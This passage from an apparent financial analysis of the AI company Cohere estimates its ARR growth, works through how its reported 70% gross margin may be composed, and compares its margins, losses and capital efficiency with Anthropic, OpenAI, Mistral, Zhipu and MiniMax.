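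| ARR at end of September 2025 | Assumption | ARR a year later | Growth per quarter since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130m | Cohere won several large contracts in early October | $345m | 13% |
| $144m | ARR rose in a straight line from May to October | $382m | 17% |
| $150m | ARR did not change in early October | $398m | 18% |
| $166m | The October figure was out of date, and new business grew by 50% a quarter | $440m | 22% |

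The results are slightly low, because Cohere said "more than" 165%. They also assume that it calculated ARR the same way in both years.

In every row, growth was much slower in 2026 than in 2025. The 165% figure makes this somewhat harder to see because it covers twelve months that include the last quarter of 2025, when Cohere grew very fast. Starting from $150 million, ARR grew by a factor of 1.6 in that quarter and by a factor of 1.66 over the next three quarters combined.

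Growth slowed in dollars too. Cohere apparently added $90 million of ARR in the last ten weeks of 2025, then about $158 million in the first nine months of 2026, or $53 million a quarter. Businesses often sign contracts before their budgets run out at the end of the year, which could explain some of the slowdown. An out-of-date October figure would explain more of it. If ARR was $166 million at the end of September 2025, Cohere added $74 million in the last quarter and an average of $67 million in each of the next three, which is a much milder slowdown.

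Cohere's annual growth rate will probably fall sharply from the published 165% when the company reports its ARR for the end of 2026, even if quarterly growth stays at 18%. Another quarter at that rate would raise ARR from about $400 million to $470 million, which is 96% above the $240 million of a year earlier.

Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha complicates the comparison. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reported on 16 September that the two companies had signed the agreement and were waiting for regulators to approve it. A buyer normally includes another company's sales only after it takes control, so unless approval came within two weeks, the 165% growth figure should not include Aleph Alpha's revenue. But no accounting rule stops a private company from adding a future subsidiary's contracts to its ARR, and Cohere has not published a figure for its own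 business alone. If Cohere started from $150 million, every $10 million of ARR from Aleph Alpha would add about seven percentage points to the growth.

Cohere's purchase of Cognosys, the Vancouver start-up behind the Ottogrid software, is unlikely to affect the growth comparison. BetaKit reported the deal in May 2025, so any revenue from it would be in both the September 2025 figure and the figure a year later. Cognosys was also tiny, having raised a $2 million seed round. Cohere has since proposed to buy AISLE to strengthen its security products, but has announced only a letter of intent. If either AISLE or Aleph Alpha becomes part of Cohere before the end of 2026, the year-end ARR could exceed $470 million even if Cohere's own sales don't improve.

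The $400 million remains an inference. Sacra added the 165% to its company profile after the October announcement, but its latest dollar figure for Cohere's revenue is still the $240 million from 2025.

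## Work out where the 70% gross margin comes from

Gross margin is a share of recognised revenue, which was probably roughly $120 million for Cohere in 2025, not the $240 million of ARR. A 70% margin would mean that Cohere spent about $36 million on delivering its products and had about $84 million left for everything else. At that revenue, every $1.2 million that Cohere moves into or out of cost of revenue changes the margin by one percentage point.

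### What goes into cost of revenue

For a company that sells AI models, inference is usually the largest delivery cost, ahead of hosting and customer support. Fees to cloud partners normally count as delivery costs too, although Anthropic puts them under sales and marketing.

Training costs usually don't count against gross margin, but the same chips can serve customers by day and train models at night, so a company has to decide how to split the bill. Sacra points out that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure covers more than serving customers, so it doesn't establish a gross margin. If Cohere spent $20 million a year on shared chips, assigning 50% of the bill to customers instead of 60% would raise its margin by about 1.7 points.

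A company can also choose how to classify the cost of free usage. A request from someone trying out a model costs as much to answer as a paid one, and the company can count that cost as either delivery or marketing. The Information reported in 2026 that some AI start-ups book part of their inference spending as marketing, and gave the coding tool Cursor as an example. Booking the cost as marketing improves gross margin without changing the company's total loss. This probably matters less for Cohere, which sells to businesses and has far fewer free users than ChatGPT.

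Cohere's staff costs are harder to classify. On its *Private deployments* page, Cohere promises customers solutions architects who tailor the installation, machine learning specialists who optimise the model, and customer success managers. Installation that a customer has paid for belongs in cost of revenue. But the same architect may have helped to win the contract, which is a selling expense, and Cohere could classify the specialists' work as research if it reuses their improvements elsewhere.

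Suppose a bank pays Cohere $3 million for a year of North and $1 million for installation, and Cohere spends $400,000 on support and $800,000 on the engineers who install it. The first-year gross margin is 70% if Cohere counts the engineers in cost of revenue, and 90% if it books them under research or sales.

CNBC did not report which of these costs Cohere included, or whether the 70% follows accounting rules or is an adjusted figure. An adjusted figure would often leave out the cost of shares given to support staff as part of their pay.

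### Who pays for the chips

In a private deployment, the customer pays for the chips. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says the customer manages the infrastructure with Cohere's guidance and, if it runs the models on its own premises, also buys the servers and the GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Cohere provides a licence key and downloadable software packages, according to its *Private Deployment* set-up guide. Another copy of a finished model costs Cohere almost nothing, so most of its spending on these customers should be on people.

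Some customers have a similar arrangement through a cloud platform. Microsoft's truptiparkar (2025), in *Cohere Models Now Available on Managed Compute in Azure AI Foundry Models*, announced that customers could run Cohere's models on their own Azure computing allotment and pay an hourly fee that compensates Cohere. The fee was $17.125 per GPU for Command A and $3.50 per instance, or running copy, for Rerank 3.5. Cohere doesn't pay for the chips, but Microsoft may keep part of the fee.

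More often, cloud customers pay by the token and the platform runs the chips. The platform covers that cost from its cut of the sale, so Cohere's gross margin depends heavily on whether it reports revenue gross or net. If the platform keeps $40 of a $100 sale, Cohere's margin is near 100% if it reports only its $60 as revenue, but 60% if it reports the full $100 and counts the $40 as a delivery cost.

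Cohere has to supply the chips for Model Vault, its dedicated service. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* describes servers and GPUs reserved for a single customer, with Cohere handling maintenance and scaling. The customer pays for each hour a GPU runs, busy or not, so quiet periods cost Cohere less than they would on a service that charges by the token. Cohere still needs spare chips for customers who want to expand at short notice.

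Cohere's prices let us estimate how this affects the margin. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* lists Rerank 3.5 at $5 an hour including hardware, which is $1.50 more than the Azure fee without hardware. If the extra $1.50 exactly covers the hardware, Cohere earns $3.50 an hour either way, but its margin before support costs is 70% in Model Vault and close to 100% on Azure. This estimate is rough because the two instances may differ in size.

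Discounts lower the margin further. A customer who commits to Rerank 3.5 for a year pays $32,500, or $3.71 an hour, 26% below the hourly price. With hardware still at $1.50 an hour, the margin before support drops to about 60%. Model Vault also runs open models from other developers, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Margins on those are probably thinner, because any hosting company can offer the same models.

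Cohere pays for the chips behind its own metered service and carries the risk that they sit idle. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and can process $10 worth of requests in that hour. The margin is 70% when the chip is fully busy, 40% when it is busy half the time, and zero when it is busy 30% of the time.

More efficient models and chips help Cohere most on this service. BetaKit reported Cohere's claim that Command A, released in March 2025, beat leading competitors on key tests with much less computing power. According to the economist DeLong, the newest chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as Nvidia's H100 and cost about 70% more, which would cut the cost of a token by at least 90%. Cohere keeps such savings when it charges by the token, at least until competitors lower their prices, but in a private deployment the customer keeps them. In Model Vault, efficiency may reduce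 Cohere's sales, because customers pay by the number of GPUs, according to Cohere's *Supported Models* page, and a more efficient model needs fewer.

Competition could quickly take the savings away. Patience (2026) warned in *Cohere’s Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO* that the largest AI companies could subsidise their prices in a price war over inference and squeeze out specialists with high margins.

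### What Cohere has said about private deployments

In May 2025 Cohere told Reuters that roughly 85% of its business came from private deployments, "with margins reaching 80%". It also said most of its revenue came from long-term contracts. "Reaching" could describe the average private deployment or only the most profitable ones.

If private deployments brought in 85% of revenue at an average margin of 80%, they contributed 68 points of the 70% overall margin (0.85 × 80). The other 15% of revenue then contributed only two points, which means a margin of about 13%. That would be poor but possible for a metered service with many idle chips. If private deployments averaged 75%, the rest of the business earned about 42%, which seems more plausible. So 80% was probably near the top of the range, although Cohere gave that figure in May and the 70% covers the whole year.

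Private deployments would have brought in about $102 million of the estimated $120 million. Even at an 80% margin, they would have cost about $20 million to provide, which is a lot when the customer pays for the chips. If a support engineer costs $200,000 a year (an assumption), $20 million would cover about 100 people. That is a high number for a company that had 450 employees in the spring of 2026, but it is conceivable because Cohere helps each customer with its installation.

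The other possibility is that Cohere pays for the chips in some of the deployments it calls private. Model Vault could easily fall under that label, since the hardware serves a single customer. Patience describes it as running in customers' own private clouds or on their premises, but according to Cohere's documentation, Cohere manages it. Model Vault can't explain much of the 2025 margin, because Cohere introduced it only towards the end of that year. But if Cohere counts it as private deployment, the share could hold at 85% in 2026 while the margin falls. Sacra still gives the 85% figure in its 2026 profile, so there is no sign yet of how the share has moved.

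### How the mix of sales moves the margin

In this example with invented numbers, a company has $100 million in sales and earns a fixed margin on each way of delivering its models. In the second case, customers who account for $15 million in sales choose the dedicated service instead of running the models themselves.

| How the customer gets the model | Gross margin | Sales, first case | Gross profit | Sales, second case | Gross profit |
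|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private deployment | 75% | $85m | $63.75m | $70m | $52.5m |
| Cloud platforms | 60% | $5m | $3m | $5m | $3m |
| Dedicated service | 50% | $0m | $0m | $15m | $7.5m |
| Own metered service | 30% | $10m | $3m | $10m | $3m |
| Total | | $100m | $69.75m | $100m | $66m |

The overall margin drops from 69.75% to 66%, although the prices and costs in every row stay the same. In this example, moving $1 million of the company's $100 million in sales between private deployment and the dedicated service raises or lowers the overall margin by 0.25 percentage points.

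A lower margin isn't necessarily bad, because gross profit can still rise. If the company had instead kept all its private customers and sold another $30 million of the dedicated service, its margin would have fallen to about 65%, but its gross profit would have risen by 22%, to $84.75 million.

### The 25 basis points

If Cohere's gross margin was exactly 70% in 2025, an increase of 25 basis points means it was 69.75% in 2024. On $120 million of sales, the increase is worth $300,000, roughly the cost of one or two engineers. Moving those engineers from the support budget to the research budget would be enough to produce it. CNBC gave the margin only as "around 70%", so the increase is probably smaller than the rounding in that figure.

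Cohere's ARR rose almost fourfold over the same year. Recognised revenue probably rose a little more than threefold, since interpolating linearly between the dated figures gives about $37 million for 2024. Cost of revenue would then have risen from about $11 million to $36 million, so each additional dollar of sales cost about 30 cents to deliver, the same as before.

This is a little surprising for a software company, because some delivery costs, such as pay for a basic support team, should grow more slowly than sales. If half of Cohere's 2024 delivery costs had stayed fixed and the other half had grown with revenue, the 2025 margin would have been about 80%.

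One possible explanation is that Cohere adds computing power in proportion to demand, as the memo describes. If costs rise in proportion to sales, the margin stays the same however fast the company grows.

Rapid growth may also have held the margin down, because installation is most expensive at the start of a contract. About three quarters of Cohere's ARR at the end of 2025 was new that year, if its ARR started at $62 million and few customers left. For example, if contracts have a gross margin of 65% in their first year and 80% afterwards, a company that gets two thirds of its revenue from first-year contracts has an overall margin of 70%. That margin rises to 72.5% when first-year contracts fall to half of revenue. If installation costs did hold Cohere's margin down, it should improve as growth slows.

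The flat margin is harder to explain because private deployments should have made up a larger share of Cohere's sales in 2025, the first full year of that strategy, than in 2024. With the invented margins in the table, moving a tenth of sales from the metered service to private deployment adds 4.5 points to the gross margin. Either most of Cohere's revenue already came from private deployments, or something cancelled the gain, such as discounts for large customers or more support for North.

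A mix-up of units could also explain the puzzle, if the margin rose by 25 percentage points rather than 25 basis points. It would then have been about 45% in 2024, which would fit a company that had since stopped paying for many of its customers' chips. But there is no evidence of such a mistake, and BetaKit repeated CNBC's figure of 25 basis points.

An annual average can also hide a trend within the year. Quarterly margins of 74%, 72%, 69% and 65% would average 70%, even though the margin fell every quarter. Weighting them by Cohere's estimated quarterly sales gives about 69%, because the quarter with the lowest margin also has the highest sales. Quarterly accounts would show whether there was such a trend. They would also show whether large licence fees that Cohere recognised upfront had raised the margin in some quarters, before the related support costs were recorded.

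### Gomez's comparison with traditional software

In December 2025, Gomez told The Information that Cohere's gross margins were "much closer to traditional software sales" than to those of bigger AI developers. He didn't give a number, but the memo did two months later.

In early 2024, The Information reported that Anthropic's gross margin was 50% to 55% in December 2023, and cited the investment firm Meritech Capital for an average of 77% among listed cloud software companies. Cohere's 70% is seven percentage points below the software average and at least 15 above Anthropic's margin, so Gomez's remark is consistent with those figures. But the figures were almost two years old when he made it, and AI companies' margins change much faster than those of established software firms.

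Seven points is still a sizeable gap. The average cloud software company in that comparison spent 23 cents to deliver a dollar of sales, and Cohere spent 30. To match that average on $120 million of revenue, Cohere would have had to cut its delivery costs by about $8 million, or almost a quarter.

The comparison also favors Cohere, because cloud software companies pay for the servers their customers use, and their 77% margin already accounts for that cost. For most of Cohere's sales, the customer normally pays for the hardware. Cohere should therefore have a higher margin than cloud software companies, unless its products need far more work from its own engineers or it is paying for more chips than its description of the business suggests.

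## Compare Cohere with frontier labs and other model sellers

Cohere's 70% gross margin is a little low for a software company, but in early 2026 it looked very high for a company that develops AI models. The press had reported much lower margins for frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models. Anthropic has since published accounts, and on at least one measure its margin is now higher than Cohere's.

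### Sales, growth and margins in 2025

AI companies can double in size within months, so their figures are only comparable if the dates match. Like the memo, this table covers 2025, except for Mistral's annualized revenue, which is from February 2026.

| Company | Recognised revenue | Multiple of 2024 revenue | Annual pace at year-end | Gross margin | What the margin measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
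| Cohere | about $120m (estimate) | about 3.2 | $240m | about 70% | Cohere's own figure, definition unpublished |
| Anthropic | $4.6bn | 11.9 | $9bn | about 40% | Leaked projection, leaves out training |
| OpenAI | $13.1bn | 3.5 | over $20bn | 33% | Leaked adjusted figure, probably counts free users |
| Mistral | – | – | over $400m | – | No published margin |
| Zhipu | about $100m | 2.3 | – | 41% | Annual results, mostly on-premises sales |
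| MiniMax | $79m | 2.6 | – | 25% | Annual results, mostly consumer apps |

Cohere's revenue is the straight-line estimate, and Anthropic's comes from its prospectus. In February 2026, CNBC reported OpenAI's revenue as $13.1 billion, a month after its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $20 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese model companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish annual results.

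Anthropic's revenue was about 38 times Cohere's in 2025, measured by either recognised revenue or annualised revenue at the end of the year. At the end of 2024, it was 16 times Cohere's, based on Sacra's figure for Cohere. Cohere grew faster than Zhipu and MiniMax, and about as fast as OpenAI, though from a far smaller base.

The Information reported in January 2026 that Anthropic was projecting a margin of about 40% for 2025, ten percentage points less than it had hoped, because running its models on Google's and Amazon's servers had cost more than planned. In February, The Information reported that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33%, down from 40% in 2024. Cohere's memo became public between those two reports, so its 70% margin looked exceptional.

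The Information had reported in December 2025 that OpenAI also had a much higher figure, a "compute margin" that reached about 70% that October. This is the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models for paying users, so it excludes the cost of serving the many people who use ChatGPT for free. Cohere has few free users, which arguably makes the compute margin the fairer comparison. By that measure, OpenAI had caught up with Cohere before the memo went out, although a compute margin also excludes the cost of support staff, which Cohere presumably counts.

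A high margin on small sales doesn't bring in much money. With a 40% gross margin, Anthropic made about $1.8 billion in gross profit in 2025, or 22 times Cohere's $84 million.

### Companies nearer Cohere's size

Mistral, based in Paris, is Cohere's closest rival in sovereign AI, which a country or institution can run under its own legal and technical control. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Cohere's was $70 million in February 2025, so Mistral went from less than a third of Cohere's size to well ahead of it in twelve months. Mistral is a better comparison for Cohere than Anthropic is, because it makes a similar pitch to similar customers, and it clearly grew faster than Cohere.

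Mistral is building data centres in France and Sweden, so it will bear the costs of owning chips, which Cohere mostly leaves to its customers. This should give Mistral a lower gross margin than Cohere, at least until the data centres fill up.

Zhipu is the most useful comparison for margins, because its sales were close to Cohere's in 2025 and it reports on-premises and cloud sales separately. About three quarters of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own machines. Those sales had a gross margin of about 49%, compared with 19% for cloud sales. Gomez's argument that private deployment earns more therefore holds at Zhipu too.

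The level and direction of Zhipu's margins are less encouraging. If Cohere had earned Zhipu's margins on its own mix of 85% private deployment and 15% everything else, its overall margin would have been about 45%, not 70%. Lower software prices in China could explain much of the difference, and Zhipu may do more installation work per customer. But Zhipu's on-premises margin also fell 17 points from about 66% in 2024, in a year when its on-premises sales roughly doubled, while Cohere reported almost no change over the same period. Zhipu's decline shows that selling software that runs on someone else's chips doesn't guarantee a stable margin.

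MiniMax earns most of its revenue from consumer apps, including chatbots that play characters, and these apps lower its overall margin. In the first nine months of 2025, they had a gross margin of about 5%, compared with about 69% for the part of the company that sells model access to developers and businesses. The latter nearly matches Cohere's gross margin, and MiniMax reached it mainly with models it hosts itself, so private deployment is evidently not the only way to reach a 70% margin.

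### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its 2026 revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of the same quarter in 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

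Cohere's ARR probably grew by about 18% a quarter over those nine months. Even in its slowest quarter, the third, Anthropic grew by 47%. In the second, it grew by 144%.

The comparison looks somewhat different in run-rate figures, which show a slowdown sooner than quarterly revenue does. Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by late May, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Sacra puts it at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. It therefore grew 23% in those last three months or a little more, which is not much faster than Cohere. But Anthropic added $15 billion of annual sales in that time, while Cohere was adding about $53 million a quarter.

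Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown mainly on its models, which had lost ground to OpenAI's in practical use. He also mentions complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data when they use its Fable models, and claims that usage dips in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters.

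Anthropic's largest cost is computing. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, on compute and infrastructure, both to train new models and to serve customers. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculated that each dollar of this spending brought in only about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. That figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter.

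The change turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Nolan reports that, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, compared with 19% the quarter before.

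### What the 85% margin measures

Anthropic's 85% gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of answering customers' requests. It excludes training, so it is compatible with the company's accounts, which show compute spending at 58% of revenue. The 85% figure became widely known through Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter that The Information published the week Anthropic filed. According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis used the same figure in a discussion on 27 October and called it an "inference gross margin".

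SemiAnalysis also gave a "compute margin" of 41% and an incremental gross margin of almost 90%, which are not interchangeable. The 41% is evidently what remains after training costs as well, because Anthropic had a similar share of revenue, 45%, left after all its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

If the 85% applies to that half-year, serving customers cost Anthropic 15% of $16.3 billion, or about $2.4 billion. Its total compute spending was $8.9 billion, so the other $6.5 billion must have gone to training, research and whatever else Anthropic doesn't assign to paying customers.

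This is a large improvement on the 40% reported for 2025. The cost of serving a dollar of sales would have fallen by a factor of four, from 60 cents to 15. A separate SemiAnalysis estimate makes this believable. It puts Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference computing at more than $60 million, up from about $16 million last year, which is also nearly a factor of four. The two figures are consistent, though they may share some assumptions.

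The 85% still isn't directly comparable with Cohere's 70%, because Cohere's figure should include several costs that an inference margin leaves out, such as the cloud platforms' cut. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic books their share, which Axios' source put at 6% to 10% of revenue, under sales and marketing. Moving it into cost of revenue would lower the margin from 85% to between 75% and 79%.

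Support staff would lower Anthropic's margin further, as would any computing that serves customers but is classified as something else, such as free use of Claude. If the platforms' cut is 8%, the margin is 77%. These other costs would have to equal 7% of revenue, or $1.1 billion in the first half of 2026, to bring it down to Cohere's 70%. That is about a sixth of the $6.5 billion of compute that the 85% margin doesn't count. The costs could be that high, since Anthropic has published no breakdown.

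Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter also has a floor. Compute of every kind, including training, took 48% of revenue, which left 52%. Subtracting the platforms' cut as well leaves 42% to 46%. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), published before the prospectus, implied a gross margin of about 44% for that quarter. That now looks too low, since it matches what Anthropic would report if it counted all of its training as a cost of delivery.

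Cohere's margin would also change under Anthropic's measure. If half of its $36 million in delivery costs went to engineers' pay and half to computing, its inference margin in 2025 was also 85%.

So Cohere's 30-point lead over Anthropic in 2025 had shrunk to very little by mid-2026, and may well have become a deficit. This comparison is uncertain mainly because Cohere's 70% is older than Anthropic's 85%. If cheaper inference helped Anthropic this much in a year, it should have helped Cohere too, but only on the minority of sales where Cohere pays for the chips.

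### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI also has scale, so scale alone can't explain Anthropic's results. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* puts OpenAI's revenue at about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, revenue had risen to $10 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is a loss of $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 cents. The companies may adjust their results differently, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

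Part of the revenue gap exists because OpenAI reports cloud sales net, while Anthropic counts them in full. Using Anthropic's method might add four or five billion dollars to OpenAI's revenue for the quarter, but OpenAI would still be behind Anthropic. The change would not affect OpenAI's loss.

An operating loss includes training and salaries, so it can't be compared with Cohere's gross margin. Cohere's gross margin was far higher than OpenAI's, which was reported at 33% for 2025, the latest full year available. The SemiAnalysis panel attributed OpenAI's weaker margins to the cost of serving free users and its smaller share of usage-based sales. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Sacra.

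### The case for costs that follow demand

Anthropic's accounts lend some support to the memo's argument for adding computing power only as demand grows, because they show the obligations a company takes on when it buys ahead of demand.

Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months in advance. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not the seats fill. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% while its compute costs rose 64%, but in the third quarter revenue rose 47% and compute costs rose 77%.

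Anthropic's future commitments are much larger. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, so if sales stopped growing, that year's payments would roughly equal a year's revenue. Kahn warns of this squeeze on margins.

Anthropic's payments can differ from its expenses, though, because it is leasing more equipment directly and accounting rules let it spread the cost of such leases over several years. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis said that some of Anthropic's agreements with cloud companies commit it for only 90 days, so it could shrink them quickly. A fall in demand would reduce Anthropic's margin long before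 it threatened the company.

For Cohere, the argument holds for computing costs but less well for staff costs. If its sales fell by a fifth, from $120 million to $96 million, and all of its $36 million in delivery costs fell in proportion, its margin would stay at 70%. If half of those costs were for engineers whom Cohere kept on, the margin would drop to about 66%. The same fall in sales would have a larger effect on a company with Anthropic's third-quarter ratio and entirely fixed compute costs, raising its compute spending from 58% of revenue to 73%.

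Buying compute only when customers need it also costs more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion this way on short-term capacity in the third quarter, and it told investors that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Cohere would face the same prices for its own services. In private deployments its customers face them, which protects Cohere's margin but makes the product more expensive to run.

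The larger drawback is that Cohere's costs rise with demand. Its ARR grew about fourfold in 2025, but its gross margin hardly changed. Anthropic's serving costs per dollar of sales fell by about three quarters over about a year. Cohere's arrangement limits its losses when demand falls, because its costs fall too, but so far it has not produced the gains that a fixed-cost business makes as sales grow.

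### The case for scale and better models

The opposing view is that the frontier labs no longer have to choose between growth and margins. Joey Brookhart of SemiAnalysis said Anthropic has a business model of the very highest class, noting that customers now spend nine dollars for every dollar they spent a year ago. Most pay by usage, so Anthropic earns the extra revenue with little additional selling.

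Sellers can charge more for better models. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra's price list. Better models also complete longer tasks, so each customer buys more tokens. A larger company can cut its costs by running several kinds of chips and sending each task to the chip that does it most cheaply. Anthropic has the engineers to rewrite its software for Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's processors. Supporting all four would occupy a large part of Cohere's 450 employees.

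Lorica puts Anthropic's annual revenue per employee at more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Cohere's ARR in the spring of 2026 was probably about $280 million, or $0.6 million per employee. Some of that gap exists because Cohere needs staff to install private deployments, work that selling tokens doesn't require.

But Brookhart's incremental margin of almost 90% accounts for only the cost of serving customers. With all compute included, Anthropic kept 68 cents of each extra dollar of revenue in the second quarter and only 20 cents in the third. Anthropic can't stop training and live off the 85%, because more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). If it skipped a generation of models, customers who pay by use could move most of that revenue elsewhere within months. Mowshowitz's account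 of the third quarter suggests that a few months of slightly weaker models already had an effect.

Doug O'Laughlin, the president of SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI to stay stuck in a price war. He said that in the chip industry, the second-place company usually ends up with a smaller market share and worse margins. If the same is true of AI models, whoever has the best model at the time earns the high margins, and a company of Cohere's size has no realistic chance of having the best model. Cohere's margin has to come from customers who care more about where a model runs than about whether it is the best available.

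The number of such customers depends partly on whether the frontier labs want them too. 许 reports that government contracts bring in only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and the SemiAnalysis panel took this as a sign that Anthropic has barely begun selling to this market. Yet 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $160 million, while Cohere probably sold about $150 million to all its customers in those six months.

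## Examine what the gross margin leaves out

Gross margin leaves out the costs of model training, research, sales and administration, and the memo's claim to a "capital-efficient model" depends mostly on those costs. Cohere had roughly $84 million of gross profit to pay for them in 2025, on revenue of about $120 million.

Salaries alone would have taken most of that. If 100 of Cohere's 450 employees in the spring of 2026 worked on delivering products and the other 350 cost $200,000 each, those 350 would cost $70 million a year. The $200,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one for a company based mainly in Toronto, where Asplund puts staff costs 30% to 40% below those in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cohere was probably smaller for much of 2025, but there can't have been much left over for training models, so investors must have paid for most of the training.

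### Losses and cash

Cohere hasn't published its loss for 2025, but its balance sheet gives a good idea of its loss for 2024, when the accumulated deficit grew by $419 million. Sales that year were only about $37 million, so Cohere lost about $11 for every dollar of sales. It also used up roughly $26 million of gross profit, so the costs that gross margin leaves out must have been about $445 million.

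Most of this was probably rented computing. Even 500 employees at $250,000 each would account for only $125 million of it. The remaining $320 million would have to cover training data, marketing and legal fees as well as computing, but those other expenses are unlikely to come to more than a fraction of it. Cohere owned $1.6 million of property and equipment at the end of 2024, so it can't have trained its models on its own machines.

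Cohere used cash at about the same rate. Its cash and short-term investments rose by $34 million in 2024, to $280 million, while its preferred stock, mainly money investors have paid for their shares, rose by $481 million. Cohere therefore used about $447 million. Some $72 million of that went into long-term prepayments and similar assets, which had been close to zero a year earlier. Cohere may have been reserving computing capacity, though the balance sheet doesn't show what the money was for. Cohere did not file the note on its commitments with the German register, which would show how much more it had promised to spend.

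Cohere got little of its financing from customers paying in advance. Many software companies bill a year ahead and use the money to grow. These payments appear on the balance sheet as deferred revenue. Cohere had $2.6 million in deferred revenue at the end of 2024, or about 15 days of sales at Sacra's ARR figure of $62 million.

If Cohere spent the same $445 million in 2025, it lost about $360 million, or $3 for every dollar of sales. At the 2024 rate, the $280 million would have run out in mid-August 2025, which is when Cohere announced that it had raised $500 million. Companies rarely let their cash get that low, so Cohere probably either spent more slowly in the first half of 2025 or had other money coming in.

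In December 2025, The Information counted Cohere among the start-ups that are "burning a lot less cash" because they don't develop state-of-the-art models. This is clearly true in dollars. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 26 times Cohere's loss for all of 2024. But Cohere lost $11 per dollar of sales, about ten times as much as OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair to Cohere, since young companies often have losses much larger than their sales, though it's still hard to call a loss of that size capital-efficient.

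### Capital raised for each dollar of ARR

Another way to test the claim is to divide all the money a company has raised by its ARR. Sacra lists Cohere's rounds of $40 million in 2021, $125 million in 2022, and $500 million and $100 million in 2025. 智东西 adds a round of about C$380 million ($270 million) in 2023, and BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reports a $500 million round in 2024. The rounds total $1,535 million.

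| Company and date | Capital raised so far | ARR or run rate | Raised per dollar of ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, end of 2023 | $435m | $13m | $33 |
| Cohere, end of 2024 | $935m | $62m | $15 |
| Cohere, end of 2025 | $1,535m | $240m | $6.40 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | about $30bn | $9bn | about $3.30 |

The announced rounds may be slightly incomplete. They add up to $935 million by the end of 2024, when preferred stock stood at $963 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026) gives a total of about $1.6 billion by April 2026, which makes the last ratio for Cohere $6.70.

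At the end of 2025, Anthropic had raised about half as much per dollar of annual sales as Cohere had, even though Anthropic had enormous computing bills. Its $30 billion is a sum of announced investments: $3.5 billion in March 2025, $13 billion that September, $8 billion from Amazon, about $3 billion from Google, and roughly $2 billion in other rounds. The total is approximate because some of these investments came in instalments, but Anthropic would have needed to raise $58 billion to match Cohere's ratio. Adding the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia promised in November 2025 would still have left it well short.

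The ratio makes fast-growing companies look better, since ARR can double in a few months while the capital stays the same. It also counts money the company hasn't spent. If Cohere used $447 million in 2025, as it did in 2024, it ended the year with about $430 million left and had used $1.1 billion in total, or $4.60 per dollar of ARR. Excluding unspent money would lower Anthropic's ratio too, because it can't have spent all of the $13 billion it had raised only that September.

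The ratio also leaves out long-term computing contracts, because a company can sign them without raising capital. This omission favours Anthropic, whose commitments have since reached about $895 billion. Cohere hasn't published its obligations, but they are certainly far smaller.

Cohere's own trend supports the memo better than the comparison with Anthropic does. In 2024 Cohere used about $447 million of cash while its ARR rose by $49 million, so each dollar of new ARR cost about $9. If it used the same amount in 2025, when ARR rose by $178 million, the cost would have fallen to about $2.50. That would still be high for an ordinary software company, but a big improvement in one year.

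### Who pays for the training

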